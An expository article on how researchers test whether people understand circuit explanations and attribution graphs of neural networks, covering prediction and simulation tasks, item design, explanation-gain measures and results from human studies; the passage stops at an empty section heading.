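# Testing human understanding of circuit explanations with prediction and simulation tasks

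## What circuit explanations are and why people are tested on them

A circuit explanation describes which internal parts of a neural network produced a particular behaviour and how those parts acted on one another. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers write them to help people understand, and perhaps control, what a network does. Whether readers do understand the network has to be tested, and one way is to give a person the explanation and ask what the network will do in a case the person has not seen before.

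### Features, circuits and graphs

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. Its individual units, called neurons, are poorly suited to explaining a language model because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore work with *features*, which are directions or units inside a network that they treat as single meaningful variables. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons. A feature's *activation* is its strength on a given input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a feature's activation should correlate with the presence of some concept, and that changing the activation should change behaviour related to that concept.

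Features don't come with names, so a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a *feature label*, a short description such as "places in Japan". The label is a guess from a sample, and even experienced researchers can get it wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic work behind most current graphs of this kind, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that they thought a feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could not tell the two apart from the text examples alone. A good label also doesn't show that the feature matters, because a description may predict very well when a feature is active even though the network doesn't use the feature (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

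A *circuit* is a set of connected internal components said to produce a particular behaviour. It is drawn as a diagram in which nodes represent the components and arrows, or edges, represent the influence of one node on another. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of this kind for a single prompt. It shows which features influenced other features and the output.

Suppose that a language model receives the words "In Kyoto, people pay in" and continues with "yen". An invented attribution graph for this prompt could have five nodes and four edges:

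| From | To | Strength of the edge |
|---|---|---|
| the word "Kyoto" | feature "places in Japan" | 4 |
| the word "pay" | feature "a currency comes next" | 3 |
| feature "places in Japan" | output "yen" | 2 |
| feature "a currency comes next" | output "yen" | 3 |

The strengths of a feature's incoming edges add up to its activation. "Places in Japan" has one incoming edge, of strength 4, so its activation is 4. The output "yen" receives 2 from one feature and 3 from the other, so its score is 5, and the model picks the word with the highest score. An edge's strength is the activation of its source multiplied by the weight of the connection, so an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 give the 2 in the third row. A reader of this graph learns that two separate routes contributed to the answer, one for the country and one for the kind of word the sentence needs.

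### How researchers build an attribution graph

Real graphs take more work because the network contains no labelled features to copy out. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between word positions, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of these blocks using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Substituting this network for the original blocks produces the *replacement model*, a more readable approximation of the original network that is used to compute the attribution graph. The approximation is rough, and for a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next word-piece as the original on half of a sample of test prompts.

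The researchers close this gap for the one prompt under study by adding correction terms, which appear in the graph as "error nodes" without a meaning, and by holding the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, and each feature's input is a plain sum, as in the Kyoto table, so each edge has a definite value. A program computes all the edges, which can run to millions even for a short prompt, and keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. At the usual setting, this pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20 per cent.

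Hundreds of nodes may still remain. The researchers label them, mostly by hand, and gather features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. The diagram in a published paper therefore reflects human choices about names, groupings and what to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues say that they did not try to measure whether their groupings make sense and left readers to judge that.

### Interventions, and what they check

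An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an internal component, made to see its effect. *Ablation* switches a component off, typically by setting its activation to zero. In the Kyoto example, ablating "places in Japan" should lower the score of "yen" from 5 to 3. The model might well name another currency, since "a currency comes next" would still be active. *Steering* raises or lowers a feature's activation while the model runs. Doubling the activation of "places in Japan" from 4 to 8 should raise the score of "yen" to 7.

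The researcher can also edit the prompt instead of the network's internals, say by replacing "Kyoto" with "Toronto". A reader can work out from the graph that the "places in Japan" node should become inactive. But the reader needs outside knowledge to predict that the new answer will be "dollars", since an attribution graph covers one prompt and this one has no node for Canada.

Researchers also use interventions to validate a graph. The graph describes the replacement model, which can give the same outputs as the original model by different means, so researchers need to check the graph's *faithfulness*, or how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. They intervene on the original network and see whether it responds as the graph's edges imply. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completed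 with "basketball" at 65 per cent confidence. The graph had one route from the words about sport and another from the name. When the researchers suppressed either group of features, the output "basketball" lost much of its support while the other group changed comparatively little, as expected of two parallel routes. Across many pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph and the measured effect of ablation had a rank correlation of 0.72.

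Their arithmetic example shows how much such a check can establish. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59, and the graph has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph suggests it would, and the 8 looks as though the model had added 9 to itself. A reader who took that as the rule would expect suppressing the features for the final 9 instead to give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The graph was broadly right, but the most natural exact prediction from it was wrong.

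It is easy to take a successful validation for evidence that people understand the network. The arithmetic of validation shows why it cannot be. Barez and colleagues define the *necessity* of a circuit as the fraction of the network's performance that disappears when researchers ablate the circuit:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated ÷ performance of the intact network)

If the Kyoto model gave "yen" a probability of 0.80 before the ablation and 0.20 after it, necessity would be 0.75. The companion measure, *sufficiency*, is the fraction of performance that remains when only the circuit runs normally. Both measures are calculated entirely from the network's outputs, so they don't depend on whether anyone has looked at the diagram.

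In validation, the person who decides what the graph implies is usually the same person who built it, wrote the labels and chose the groups. Ameisen and colleagues also say that they typically tried an intervention over various ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to look for a mechanism, but it does not require someone new to the graph to commit to an answer beforehand. Such readers are becoming more common. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that finds these graphs and carries out interventions on them, with a web interface for people who do not write code.

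A graph can pass validation and still be useless to readers because it is too large or its labels are misleading. An explanation can also be easy to understand but unfaithful. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show how understandable an explanation is and pay less attention to its faithfulness, which rewards persuasive explanations. The survey therefore treats causal validity and human interpretability as separate dimensions of evaluation, and looks to experiments with people to assess the second.

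### Measuring interpretability by prediction

The idea of such experiments is older than attribution graphs. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim put it into a general form in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In their view, much of the field then worked on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as short rule lists, and then compete to build better models within that class. The paper defines interpretability as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human, so any measurement of it has to include the human.

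They also argued that the property is useful because testing alone can never be complete. Nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail at a complex task, and an explanation is one way to reveal the gaps. If that is its purpose, an explanation should help people with cases that nobody has tested yet, and asking them to predict unseen cases is a fairly direct way to measure this.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep. The most demanding kind has the intended users do their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding kind gives simplified tasks to people who may have no special training. The least demanding kind uses no people and relies on a formal proxy, such as the sparsity of a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this kind most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy. By that standard,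 circuit research has often relied on proxies too early. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, measure the simplicity of a graph by the average number of steps from input to output (2.3 with their replacement model, 3.7 with an alternative design). Their intuition is that shorter chains are easier to follow, which is plausible and could be tested in an experiment.

Two of Doshi-Velez and Kim's simplified tasks became the basis of most later work. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The prediction is scored against that output, so a person who gives the correct answer where the model errs fails the item. In *counterfactual simulation*, as first described, the person also sees the output and must name a change to the input that would produce a different, desired output. For practical reasons, Hase and Bansal (2020), in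 *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed participants an edited input and had them predict the output. In this form, counterfactual simulation means predicting how the output would differ if the input were changed. Circuit explanations can also be tested with *intervention prediction*, in which a person predicts how ablation, steering or another intervention will affect an activation or an output.

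*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's behaviour. A high score alone is weak evidence that an explanation helped, because people also use their own knowledge. Anyone who knows Japan's currency will predict "yen" without a graph. The quantity of interest is therefore the *explanation gain*, the accuracy of predictions with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Barez and colleagues adopt this measure under the name explanation utility. Some experimenters also test whether any official-looking material would have helped as much, using a *placebo explanation*, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model.

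*Felt understanding* is a person's own rating of how well they understand, or their confidence in an answer. *Demonstrated understanding* is what the person can correctly predict or do on new cases. The two can differ. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants' ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped.

### Which explanations people have faced

Most controlled studies with people date from 2019 to 2023 and used vision models or small classifiers. Some showed feature images, which are pictures chosen or generated because they strongly activate one unit of a vision model. Others showed highlights on the input, marking the words, pixels or table entries that weighed most in a decision. Hase and Bansal's study mostly fits this second group. They trained 32 undergraduates on explanations of two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for income records, and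 several of their five methods scored words or variables. Other studies showed participants an entire small model, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few terms.

Attribution graphs of language models have hardly been tested on people, and no controlled study appears to exist in which participants predicted a model's behaviour from one. Part of the reason is that experiments with people are expensive and hard to scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have begun to use language models in place of participants. The graphs' developers also say that they take considerable time and effort to understand. Habit probably plays a part as well. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that all earlier circuit tracing relied on researchers who inspected examples by hand and decided ad hoc what role each feature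 played. Even Barez and colleagues, who recommend prediction tasks with a no-explanation baseline for interpretability methods in general, prioritise other things for the human interpretability of circuits, namely the written descriptions of the circuit and the balance between its sparsity and the share of variance it explains.

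## Choosing what people must predict

Anyone who runs the missing experiment with an attribution graph must first decide what to ask people. For many natural questions, like the one about Kyoto, people can find the right answer more easily without using the explanation.

### Five kinds of question

Researchers can ask people for five kinds of prediction, listed here roughly by how much a right answer reveals about a person's knowledge of the model.

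In forward simulation, people predict a model's output on a new input. They can do this with a rough rule connecting inputs to outputs, without knowing anything about the model's internals. If the model performs its task well, they don't even need the rule, because they can do the task themselves and give their own answer.

A researcher can instead show people two inputs and ask which one activates a feature more. This tests whether they know what the feature responds to, but not whether they know what the network does with it afterwards. People can take a shortcut by picking the input that shares a word or subject with the feature label.

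In counterfactual simulation, people predict how the output changes when the input changes, so they have to know which parts of the input the output depended on. Two film reviews from Hase and Bansal show how hard this can be. Their classifier rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the funny moment. One explanation gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative one, which suggests that the rating would stay positive. It did, and 5 of 6 responses were right after people saw this explanation or one other, compared with 3 of 6 before. In the other review, "bittersweet" became "teary", two more words changed, and the rating turned negative. One explanation had identified "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive rating, but to predict the effect of removing it, people needed to know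 what was necessary. Only 7 of 13 responses were right. People can take a shortcut in this task by judging whether the edited text still means the same thing.

In intervention prediction, the researcher suppresses, amplifies or swaps an internal component and asks the person to predict the result. The person has to know which components feed which others. Everyday knowledge helps less here, unless the labels reveal the answer. The question must also define the intervention, because "suppress" often means more than switching a component off. Ameisen and colleagues typically set a feature to the opposite of its original value and kept the attention patterns fixed. In the Kyoto example, this would move "places in Japan" from 4 to −4 and lower the score of "yen" to 1, whereas ablation would leave it at 3.

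The remaining task is to find an edit that would flip the answer. The person has no options to choose from and must know which way a change would push the output. But a drastic rewrite will often succeed without this knowledge, as will trial and error if the person can query the model.

### One graph, five questions

A published graph shows how easily these questions go wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" with a probability of 98 per cent. In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate a group labelled "Texas", while the "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital". Both groups then raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a group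 labelled "say Austin". A shortcut edge also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

Here is one item of each kind for this graph:

| Task | Item | Answer | What else would give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on a new input | What does the model answer when the prompt names Oakland? | Sacramento | Knowing California's capital |
| Feature activation | One "say a capital" feature promotes country capitals more than state capitals. Does a list of countries or a list of U.S. states, each with capitals, activate it more? | The list of states | A lucky guess |
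| Change to the input | Does "Austin" change if "Houston" replaces "Dallas"? | No, provided that Houston also activates "Texas" | Knowing where Houston is |
| Change to a component | What does the model answer if researchers swap the "Texas" features for "California" features? | Sacramento | Knowing California's capital |
| Edit that flips the answer | Change one word so that the model stops answering "Austin". | For example, "Dallas" to "Oakland" | Knowing that Oakland is not in Texas |

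The feature item is the only one in the table that people cannot answer from general knowledge. The label is not enough either, and a person who reasons from the words the feature promotes will probably choose the list of countries. Someone who has seen the texts that activate the feature can answer correctly.

The swap tests very little as a question for people, although it looks like the most technical item. The wording names the state that goes in, so people only have to supply its capital. The swap is still good evidence as an experiment, because a model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would have no "Texas" step to tamper with. Lindsey and colleagues made four more swaps, and the model's top answers were Atlanta for Georgia, Victoria for British Columbia, Beijing for China and Constantinople for the Byzantine Empire. A person with a good memory for capitals could get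 all five right without seeing a graph. Neither that person nor a reader of the Dallas graph would know that the three replacements from outside the United States had to be injected at eight times their normal strength, and the two states at only twice.

Geography cannot settle the following version:

*Researchers push one group of features to minus two times its normal activation and put nothing in its place. Do the "say Austin" features keep more of their activation when that group is "Texas" or when it is "Dallas"?*

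A reader who has noticed the shortcut edge that bypasses "Texas" can see that suppressing "Texas" leaves one route open, while suppressing "Dallas" closes both. If the model instead worked by a pure chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, "say Austin" would keep at least as much activation when "Dallas" is suppressed as when "Texas" is. This is because suppressing "Dallas" could at most silence "Texas", whereas suppressing "Texas" directly pushes it below zero. In the experiment, "say Austin" kept 21 per cent of its activation with "Texas" suppressed and none with "Dallas" suppressed.

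The item has to show the strengths of the edges, because a weak shortcut would reverse the answer. It has only two options, so guesses will be right half the time and a test would need many items like it. It also concerns features inside the network, where the way researchers apply an intervention can guarantee part of the agreement with the graph. This makes it a better test of whether someone can read the graph than of whether the graph is right. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important validation.

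A question about the output would have caused a different problem. When "Texas" is suppressed, "say a capital" stays fully active, so a careful reader would expect the model to name another capital. But no word received more than 11 per cent probability, and "located" and "not" were among the leading candidates. Other state capitals did appear when the researchers suppressed "Dallas", with Albany at 34 per cent and Sacramento at 33. The careful reader would get the Texas question wrong despite reading the graph correctly. An experimenter should therefore take the correct answers from the original model and write down beforehand what the graph implies for each item. Wrong answers that match the graph can then be attributed to the explanation, and those that contradict it to misreading.

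The editing item can be repaired by also requiring that the true answer still be Austin. A reader of the graph knows that the name "Dallas" supports "Austin" by two routes and might replace it with an obscure Texan town. Only running the model would show whether that works.

### Rules for writing items

The test cases must be new to the participant. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies in which people made predictions about the same inputs that the explanations covered. Some explanations print the model's predicted probability, so a participant can read off the answer. An attribution graph also shows the answer, because the output is one of its nodes. Participants who have seen a graph can be asked about other prompts or about interventions, but not about the output for the graph's own prompt. Published results are also risky as test items, since participants who follow the field may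 remember them.

The right answers should be balanced, so that nobody can score well by always giving the same one. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that each had an even chance of leaving the prediction unchanged. The published Dallas experiments, five suppressions and five swaps, are not balanced in this way. "Austin" remained the leading answer in only one of the ten, when the researchers suppressed "state" and the probability of "Austin" fell to 91 per cent. A participant who always said "the answer will no longer be Austin" would score nine out of ten. Half of the items should therefore be interventions that leave the answer unchanged, preferably ones that look likely to change it. The "state" item is a good model, because the word seems essential to the sentence but plays only a minor role in the graph.

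Some items should be cases that the model gets wrong. Otherwise, participants can predict its answers by solving the task themselves and ignoring the explanation. For this reason, Hase and Bansal gave correct and incorrect model predictions equal weight in their test inputs. A circuit may also fail to account for the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four circuits from GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a bone to", which should be completed with "Anna". They ran each circuit with the rest of the network held at average values. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts that it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those that it got wrong.

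GPT-2 erred on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one error. A participant who always named the correct recipient would then seem to understand the model very well. Oversampling the errors fixes this but brings back the problem with the Texas item, because someone who follows an incomplete circuit perfectly will be marked wrong. Scoring with the two keys helps with that problem here too.

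The best items are those on which two rival circuits imply different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues describe one such pair. The older circuit, which an earlier team worked out by hand, consists of 26 attention heads, which are units within the model's attention layers. It reproduced about 14 per cent of the model's errors on a fresh test set. An extended version, which restored heads at 63 selected positions, reproduced 75 per cent and lost only 0.41 percentage points of agreement on the correct answers. Part of the difference comes from the object of the sentence. The researchers took 137 prompts on which only the extended circuit reproduced the model's error, and replaced what its added heads had taken from the object word with content from the word "snack". The circuit then switched to the correct name on 107 of them. Neither the 26-head circuit nor common sense would give people a reason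 to expect that the object could affect who receives it.

Rival explanations don't always lead to such different predictions. In *DifFRACT* (2026), researchers tried to change the colour of an object by altering features inside an image-generating model. They chose the features either from a circuit graph or by co-activation, meaning which features tend to be active together. The requested colour appeared in 82.1 per cent of images when they used the graph and in 76.7 per cent when they used co-activation. An annotator labelled the images without knowing which method had produced each one, and nobody had to predict the results. "Will the colour change?" would be a poor question for a prediction task, because a believer in either explanation would say yes. It would be somewhat better to ask which intervention is more likely to destroy the object, since that happened in 13.8 per cent of images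 with the graph and 21.7 per cent with co-activation.

Test designers first have to choose which graphs to write items about. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. A test built only on the published examples would measure only how well people understand successful graphs.

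### When two tasks give opposite verdicts

Even with careful items, a lot can depend on the choice of task, as one experiment shows. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had the same people predict the output of a classifier that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and then edit the input to change that output. People sort such reviews with only about 60 per cent accuracy, while the models reached 88 to 90 per cent, so participants had few sound intuitions of their own to rely on.

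The 173 participants were crowd workers, with about 25 in each of seven groups. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For every review, they guessed the model's verdict, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident in its verdict or, better, reversed it. The model's response updated as they typed. They could not change the experience the review described, so "My husband and I" could become "We" but the staff could not become unfriendly. The researchers rejected edits that broke this rule or rewrote too much, so participants could not succeed by drastically rewriting the review.

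During training, most groups also saw highlights on the words that influenced the model's verdict. The test reviews had no highlights. One test review followed every two training reviews, because participants in Hase and Bansal's study had found it hard to remember what they had learned. One classifier was a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, and its highlights showed those weights. The other was BERT, a neural language model. Its highlights came from LIME or integrated gradients, two standard methods for scoring the words of a single input, or from a linear "student" model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. One group saw the student's highlights together with a list of its 20 strongest words for each verdict.

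| Model and explanation | Correct guesses (%) | Test reviews flipped (%) | Average loss of confidence at test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's weights | 60.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

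No explanation improved guessing by a statistically reliable amount, and every group stayed fairly close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. This is stronger evidence than earlier null results because participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review and so saw the model's response to about 225 texts, far more than in studies where people only look at examples. The explanations failed even for the linear model, a type researchers often call inherently interpretable. However, the groups were small, and a modest benefit remains possible. For the student's weights, the estimated gain was 3.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.0 to 8.8.

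The editing results were quite different. During training, with the highlights on screen, people who saw the linear model's weights flipped 36.7 per cent of reviews, compared with 8.2 per cent for people without highlights. Almost all of that advantage in flips disappeared when the highlights were removed. These participants still reduced the model's confidence by about 3 points more than the control group did, a difference reported as significant at the 5 per cent level in the paper's text but only at the 10 per cent level in its table. For BERT, neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped at test, but the word list did. After allowing for differences between sets of reviews, Arora and colleagues estimate that the list and the student's weights together raised the share of flipped reviews by 18.7 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6.

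The group with the word list was therefore the best at editing BERT's inputs but slightly worse than the control group at guessing its classifications. The list would have looked useless in a study with only the guessing task and clearly successful in one with only the editing task.

Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to what each task demands. To guess a verdict, a person has to weigh everything in the review. To shift it, they need only a few words that they know will move the verdict in a given direction. The researchers conclude that editing is the more sensitive measure and recommend it for future studies. Editing did reveal differences between the explanations that guessing did not, but it tested a narrow skill. Around 18 per cent of the words that this group inserted at test came from the list, and a person can insert a listed word without knowing why it works. The list also came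 from a different model, which gave the same verdict as BERT on 88 per cent of reviews, so it did not describe BERT's own workings.

For circuit explanations, this is a reason not to treat a successful edit as the highest level of understanding, even though it leaves the least room for guessing. A participant with a list of cities and states could repeatedly change the model's answer from "Austin" without knowing that the model has a "Texas" step. To claim that people understood the steps, an experimenter has to ask about them, for example by having participants compare the effects of suppressing "Texas" and suppressing "Dallas".

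## Measuring what the explanation adds

Suppose people who have studied the Dallas graph correctly predict the results of new interventions 68 per cent of the time. If similar people without the graph are right 60 per cent of the time, the explanation gain is 8 percentage points. If they are also right 68 per cent of the time, the graph has added nothing.

### What people predict without an explanation

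People make systematic guesses about a model's outputs even when they know nothing about the model. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, showed participants 89 photographs and asked which of two labels an image classifier had given to each. One of the two was always the true label. The classifier had got 30 photographs right and 59 wrong, so always choosing the true label would have matched its answers only 34 per cent of the time. The 41 participants who saw no explanations chose the true label on 73 per cent of trials. Yang and colleagues interpret this as projection, in which people find such photographs easy and expect the classifier to see what they see.

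Raw accuracy therefore depends heavily on the choice of items. Someone who picks the true label 73 per cent of the time, whatever the classifier did, would score 73 per cent on items the classifier got right and 27 per cent on items it got wrong. That person knows equally little about the classifier in both cases.

Another 46 participants saw each photograph with a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the classifier. The maps raised accuracy by about 14 points on the photographs that the classifier got wrong and lowered it by about 3 points on those it got right. The average gain was 8 points, although accuracy fell on 33 of the 89 photographs. This average depends on the mix of items too. If the two effects stayed the same, the average gain would be 5 or 6 points with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the answers were instead a random sample from a classifier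 that is right 90 per cent of the time, the maps would lower average accuracy by about 1 point. Experimenters who oversample errors should therefore report the gain separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues also proposed a formula for how people use a map. A person starts with an expectation about the label and then asks how well the map matches the one they would have drawn to justify each label:

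P(label | map, image) ∝ P(label | image) × P(map | label, image)

A person might be 70 per cent sure that the classifier answered "toaster" and 30 per cent sure that it answered "quill". If the map is four times as likely under "quill", the odds of "quill" to "toaster" become 0.3 × 4 to 0.7, which gives "quill" a probability of 63 per cent. To test the formula, the researchers had other participants outline the regions they considered important for each label. Predictions calculated from these outlines had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual answers.

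Nobody seems to have tested whether people read circuits this way. If they do, a graph that matches a person's own reasoning will mostly confirm what that person would have guessed, and the gain will come from graphs that show the model doing something odd.

### Difference, ratio or share of errors removed

Researchers have expressed the gain in at least three ways. The plain difference is the one Hase and Bansal used. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, divide the accuracy of people trained with explanations by the accuracy of people trained without them, and call the result *utility*. A utility of 1 means no benefit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the difference by the largest improvement that was still possible:

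normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The choice can change how impressive a result looks:

| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Difference | Utility | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 8 points | 1.13 | 20% |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 1.09 | 80% |

Mayne and colleagues had five language models predict the answers of 18 others, with and without those models' explanations of their own answers. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with normalised gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Normalised gain helps compare tests of unequal difficulty, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is high. On a test of 100 items, a single lucky guess could raise the score from 98 to 99 and remove half of the remaining errors.

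All three scores can fall when a model becomes easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that the normalised gain fell in this way after a language model was trained to fit its behaviour to the rules it had stated. Without seeing the rules, another model predicted the trained model's behaviour with 78.5 per cent accuracy, up from 73.0 per cent before training. This part of the benefit raised the baseline, so a gain score does not count it. Studies should therefore publish accuracy with and without the explanation as well as the gain.

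The gain from an explanation also depends on the reader. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak language models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that a weaker language model gained about twice as much as a stronger one, which predicted well without help.

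Hong and Roth also tested 28 volunteers, who saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Their accuracy was 61.4 per cent without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and 63.4 per cent with it. With 700 predictions in each condition, the difference was 14 answers. The gain ranged from −2 to +6 points depending on how the researchers had produced the follow-up question. Explanations tended to help when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, but did little when the follow-up changed a condition they had not mentioned. An attribution graph for one prompt could easily have the same weakness.

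### Testing the same people twice

Hase and Bansal measured the gain by testing each participant before and after showing the explanations. Their forward simulation test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true label and the classifier's prediction, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
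3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output on the same new inputs again, still without explanations for those inputs.

Showing explanations in the last step would have given away some answers. In the counterfactual simulation test, participants could see explanations because these were about the original input, while the question was about an edited version. Participants first answered without an explanation, seeing only the original input, its true label and the classifier's prediction for it before each question. They then answered the same items again with an explanation.

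Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation at a time. LIME listed five words or table entries with a weight for each. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction would very likely stay the same. The prototype method, which was a separate classifier, showed the stored training example it found most similar to the input. The decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that eventually reversed the prediction. The composite explanation combined all four.

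The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. It divides the same 2,166 responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test. Before the explanations, participants averaged 62.7 per cent on film reviews and 70.7 per cent on income records.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
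| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the changes were statistically significant. LIME improved predictions about income records by 11.3 points, with a margin of error of 8.8, and the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. Hase and Bansal urge caution because the margins were wide throughout, from about 8 to 13 points. The table also contains twenty comparisons, so at the 5 per cent level one should look significant by chance even if no explanation helps. LIME's result had a p-value of 0.014 and the prototype method's 0.032, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for twenty comparisons. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against large, general benefits than for the effectiveness of these two methods.

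Colin and colleagues object that everyone saw the material first without explanations and then with them, so some of the change could come from practice. A control group that repeated every step without explanations would have measured this effect. It was probably small, because practice should help in all conditions, and accuracy fell in three of the five forward tests. Colin and colleagues also object that the true labels served no purpose and could bias participants.

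### Testing separate groups

Colin and colleagues avoided the problem of order by giving each participant only one condition. They gathered data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 per condition. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new images, and repeated this twice. One group saw no explanations. Six groups saw heatmaps from different methods during training, but never during the tests. An eighth group saw an uninformative heatmap, calculated without using the classifier. Participants could look back at the training images during the tests so that they didn't have to rely on memory.

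The study had three tasks, each with a different classifier and different participants. The first classifier separated huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two families of plants by their leaves, a distinction laypeople would struggle to make unaided. The third was a standard image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the images shown were misclassified by the classifier.

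After each session the researchers calculated utility, the ratio of accuracy with explanations to accuracy without. For example, people shown explanations from the heatmap method Grad-CAM predicted the husky classifier's outputs with 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent accuracy in the three sessions. The group without explanations scored 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent, so the ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The overall utility score comes from the area under the curve through these ratios, which here is about equal to their average, 1.34.

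| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

On the husky task, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. On the leaf task, saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were. No method helped on the fox task. A researcher would have recommended Grad-CAM with some confidence after running only the husky task, but dismissed heatmaps altogether after running only the fox task.

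Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed in the fox task because they show where a classifier looks but not what it finds there. Knowing that it looks at the snow is useful, but knowing that it looks at the ears helps much less when both animals have ears and the shape is what matters. The highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task, which supports this explanation, though three tasks are a small basis for a pattern. Feature labels in a circuit are meant to describe what the model has found, so a graph might succeed where heatmaps fail, but the experiment gives no evidence for or against this.

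The researchers also checked whether faithfulness predicted utility. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels a heatmap ranked highest and seeing how far the classifier's score dropped. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Circuit researchers who validate graphs by ablation can't assume that a graph with better results will be more useful to readers.

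### Placebos, shuffled labels and simple rules

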